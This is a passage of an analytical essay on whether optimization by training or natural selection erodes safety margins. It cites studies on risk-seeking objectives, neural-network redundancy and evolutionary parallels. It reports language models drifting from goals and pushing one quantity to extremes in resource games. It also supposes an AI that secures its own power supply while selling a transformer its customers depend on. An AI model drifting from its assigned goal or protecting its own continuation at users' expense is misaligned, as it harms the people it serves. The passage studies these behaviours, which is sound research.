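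With a positive $\beta$, the models became more likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts, while their accuracy on a single attempt stayed the same or improved. Training for this makes sense when a wrong attempt uses little computing time and a checker can pick out the right one. It makes less sense for a live power grid, where an operator can't try a thousand settings and keep the best.

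*RiskPO* (2025) reports that the opposite choice, a risk-averse objective, also improves reasoning. Since both approaches help models reason, "risk-averse" in a paper's title is poor evidence that the resulting model protects against disasters.

Borrowing from biology, *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) suggests giving an agent internal variables that it must keep within a healthy range, and subtracting a penalty from its reward when they leave that range. This is meant to keep success at a task from making up for internal breakdown. A weighted penalty doesn't guarantee this, because a large enough reward can still outweigh it. Developers would need an absolute limit, or a penalty that grows without bound as the variable nears breakdown. Either would protect the agent's own condition, which may have little to do with the reserves of the people it serves.

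### Can language models keep several things in balance?

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models hold quantities within a safe range or push them to extremes. It used GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small models that are now well behind the best. Each model played simple resource games, with ten runs of 100 steps per game, and saw the results of all its earlier actions.

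Both models largely succeeded at keeping one quantity near a target despite random disturbances. With two independent quantities, they often acted sensibly for a while and then lost control of one. In one run, GPT-4o mini managed both for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second until it was 227 above its target of 100. In another, it added larger amounts each time and finished almost 11,000 above the target.

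A different game rewarded balanced harvests of two resources. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began by harvesting both fairly evenly, then took only the first resource for the last 90 steps and ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. A hint about the need for balance improved performance, but some failures remained.

These runs resemble the behaviour the margin claim predicts, but the games offered no way to raise the reward by neglecting a quantity, so the runaway behaviour lowered the score. The models may just have been copying their own recent moves, one of the explanations Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. In a stock-trading simulation, newer models kept to their goal under pressure but often drifted from it after reading a history in which a weaker model had drifted.

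It is also unclear how often the runaway behaviour happens. *BioBlue* calls the failures systematic but gives no overall rates. *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* (Pihlakas, 2025), a post by a *BioBlue* co-author, says that models "occasionally" flip into maximizing a single objective. It describes plans to measure automatically how often and how early this happens, and to test remedies such as deleting the recent history.

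Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suspect that models learn to combine rewards too simply. If an agent divides ten units between two needs and its score is the plain sum, then 10 and 0 is as good as 5 and 5. If the score is the sum of the logarithms, 5 and 5 scores 3.2, while 10 and 0 scores minus infinity. They propose training on scores like the logarithmic one. This would protect every quantity included in the score, because a single zero would ruin the total, as it does in a geometric mean, but it would not protect quantities that were left out.

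In the simulated markets of *Agent Bazaar* (2026), making stability a training objective seems to have helped more than general ability did. Language models ran firms that undercut one another's prices until the market collapsed, and larger models were not reliably better at avoiding this. A model with 9 billion weights, trained to keep markets stable and resist fraud, outscored all the leading models in the test. Its firms also steadied the market for untrained competitors.

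### Spare parts inside a trained network

Trained networks provide the best evidence against the margin claim in machine learning. Developers can often prune, or delete, many of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy. When researchers disable one part of a language model, later parts sometimes partly compensate. So training seems to leave plenty of spare capacity, even though it is a powerful optimizer.

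Most of this capacity fails the first condition for a counterexample, because keeping it doesn't worsen the score. The developer pays for the electricity and chips that extra weights need, but the loss usually measures only the quality of the output.

Some training methods even reward redundancy, and so preserve duplicate parts as a margin against failure. Many developers add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. If two weights of 0.5 can do the same job as a single weight of 1, splitting the job cuts that part of the penalty from 1 to 0.5. Other developers switch off random parts of the network during training, so a network that relies on any one part scores worse.

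Most weights also stay moderate, contrary to what Russell's sentence about unconstrained variables might suggest, though a few special ones can reach the hundreds. In very wide networks with suitable starting values, the average weight hardly changes, because there are so many weights that small changes to each are enough. A weight that has no effect on the score isn't pushed in either direction.

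This is a good objection to a careless reading of Russell, but he was warning about things in the world that people care about, and weights are the means by which a network acts on those things. A controller whose weights are all close to zero can still order the sale of every spare transformer.

Redundancy inside a model is therefore very weak evidence about margins in what the model controls. Duplicate parts make a network carry out its policy more reliably, even if that policy is to run a reservoir nearly dry. A network with no spare parts could keep the reservoir full if its training rewarded that. Researchers would have to measure the water left in the reservoir to find out how training affects that margin.

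Steven Frank has suggested that his paradox of robustness may also apply to neural networks. *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarizes a talk in which he gives warm-blooded animals as an example of the paradox, since a steady body temperature can let them function with less robust proteins.

Frank's parallel starts from the puzzling fact that a network may keep improving on new data after its performance on the training data has levelled off. He proposes that the network first memorizes details, which is a disadvantage if training penalizes complexity, and later relies on general patterns that organize those details. The general patterns would then correspond to body temperature control, and the network could simplify what lies beneath them.

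Frank admits that this is speculative. The parallel also depends on parts being a burden to keep, and in many networks that burden is slight. In the discussion after the talk, he noted that such burdens are more pervasive in biology, where an organism has to maintain every gene and make every protein. If he is right, networks with a stronger penalty on their weights should lose more of their low-level reliability once they have learned the general patterns, while networks without a penalty could keep the old parts.

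### How closely training resembles natural selection

The rules by which selection and training change a system turn out to be very similar. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes both in the form

$$\Delta\theta = Mf + b + \xi.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for an organism's traits or a network's weights, and $f$ is the slope, meaning how much the score rises as each trait or weight changes. $M$ sets how far a given slope moves $\theta$, $b$ covers influences such as momentum from earlier steps, and $\xi$ is random noise.

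In natural selection, $M$ is the amount of variation in the population. If a trait has a variance of 0.04 and relative fitness rises by 0.5 per unit of the trait, selection shifts the average by 0.02 in one generation, assuming offspring fully inherit the trait. *Gradient descent*, the standard way to train a network, moves a weight by the same 0.02 if the slope of the score is 0.5 and the programmer sets the step size to 0.04. Selection can't change a trait that doesn't vary in the population, however much the trait would affect fitness, whereas gradient descent can adjust any weight that affects the score.

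Grimmer (2026) goes further in *Direct From Darwin* and derives standard training algorithms from evolutionary principles. Grimmer considers an asexual population that is divided into lineages and whose genes vary on a continuous scale. In this model, stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a random sample of the data at each step, exactly simulates evolution if the programmer adds noise of a particular size. That size depends on the mutation rate and on how the variation within a lineage changes. Adam, a popular algorithm, needs a small change to how it handles momentum.

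Grimmer objects that Frank's equation classifies algorithms without showing which evolutionary process could produce them. His own derivation covers only asexual populations, so it leaves out the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction.

The likeness also shows up in practice. *Evolution strategies* train a network by making many slightly altered copies, scoring them, and moving the weights towards the better ones. Grimmer cites a proof by Whitelam and colleagues that random mutation of a network's weights approximates gradient descent with noise, which helps explain why the two methods have performed comparably in tests. But Millhouse and colleagues report that gradient descent dominates much of machine learning. One reason is that gradient descent can calculate the slope for every weight from a single example, while population-based methods have to estimate it from many trials.

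Scoring a population of slightly different designs favours those that still work after small changes. Suppose one design scores 10 but its altered copies average 6, while another scores 9 and its copies average 8.5. With enough mutation, the second wins. Grimmer describes this effect in digital organisms, where biologists call it "survival of the flattest", and notes that earlier work linked it to the way gradient descent settles in flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. This protects against errors in the design itself, but not against rare events, such as a storm, that never appear in the score.

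So a similar update rule doesn't determine the margins, which depend on the score the rule increases. In a standard equation for natural selection that Grimmer quotes, a population climbs the slope of the *logarithm* of its average fitness. That slope is the ordinary slope divided by average fitness, so when average fitness falls to a tenth, the same difference between types counts ten times as much in that generation. Adding up the logarithms over generations gives geometric mean growth. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards themselves, so a disastrous episode gets no such extra weight. A developer could add the logarithm, and the learned transformation that Baumann and colleagues describe does roughly this for the coin game.

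Selection also works without a list of objectives. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that a single minimal criterion, survival to reproductive age, has been enough to produce flight, vision and hearing together. In reinforcement learning, designers have to supply the rewards. Selecting for survival protects anything an organism needs, including things no designer would have thought to list.

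Some evolutionary programs use a minimal criterion of this kind. Millhouse and colleagues describe one by Ken Stanley in which mazes evolve alongside programs that solve them. A solver may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one solver solves it. A solver that already passes gains nothing by improving further, so it isn't rewarded for trading away a reserve.

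Real organisms face more than a minimal survival test, because selection also favours those that leave more offspring. Some salmon, for example, die after spawning. A survival test rewards a system only for protecting what it needs to survive. An AI system that had to keep itself running would have a reason to secure its own power supply, but it could still sell the electrical transformer that its customers depend on.
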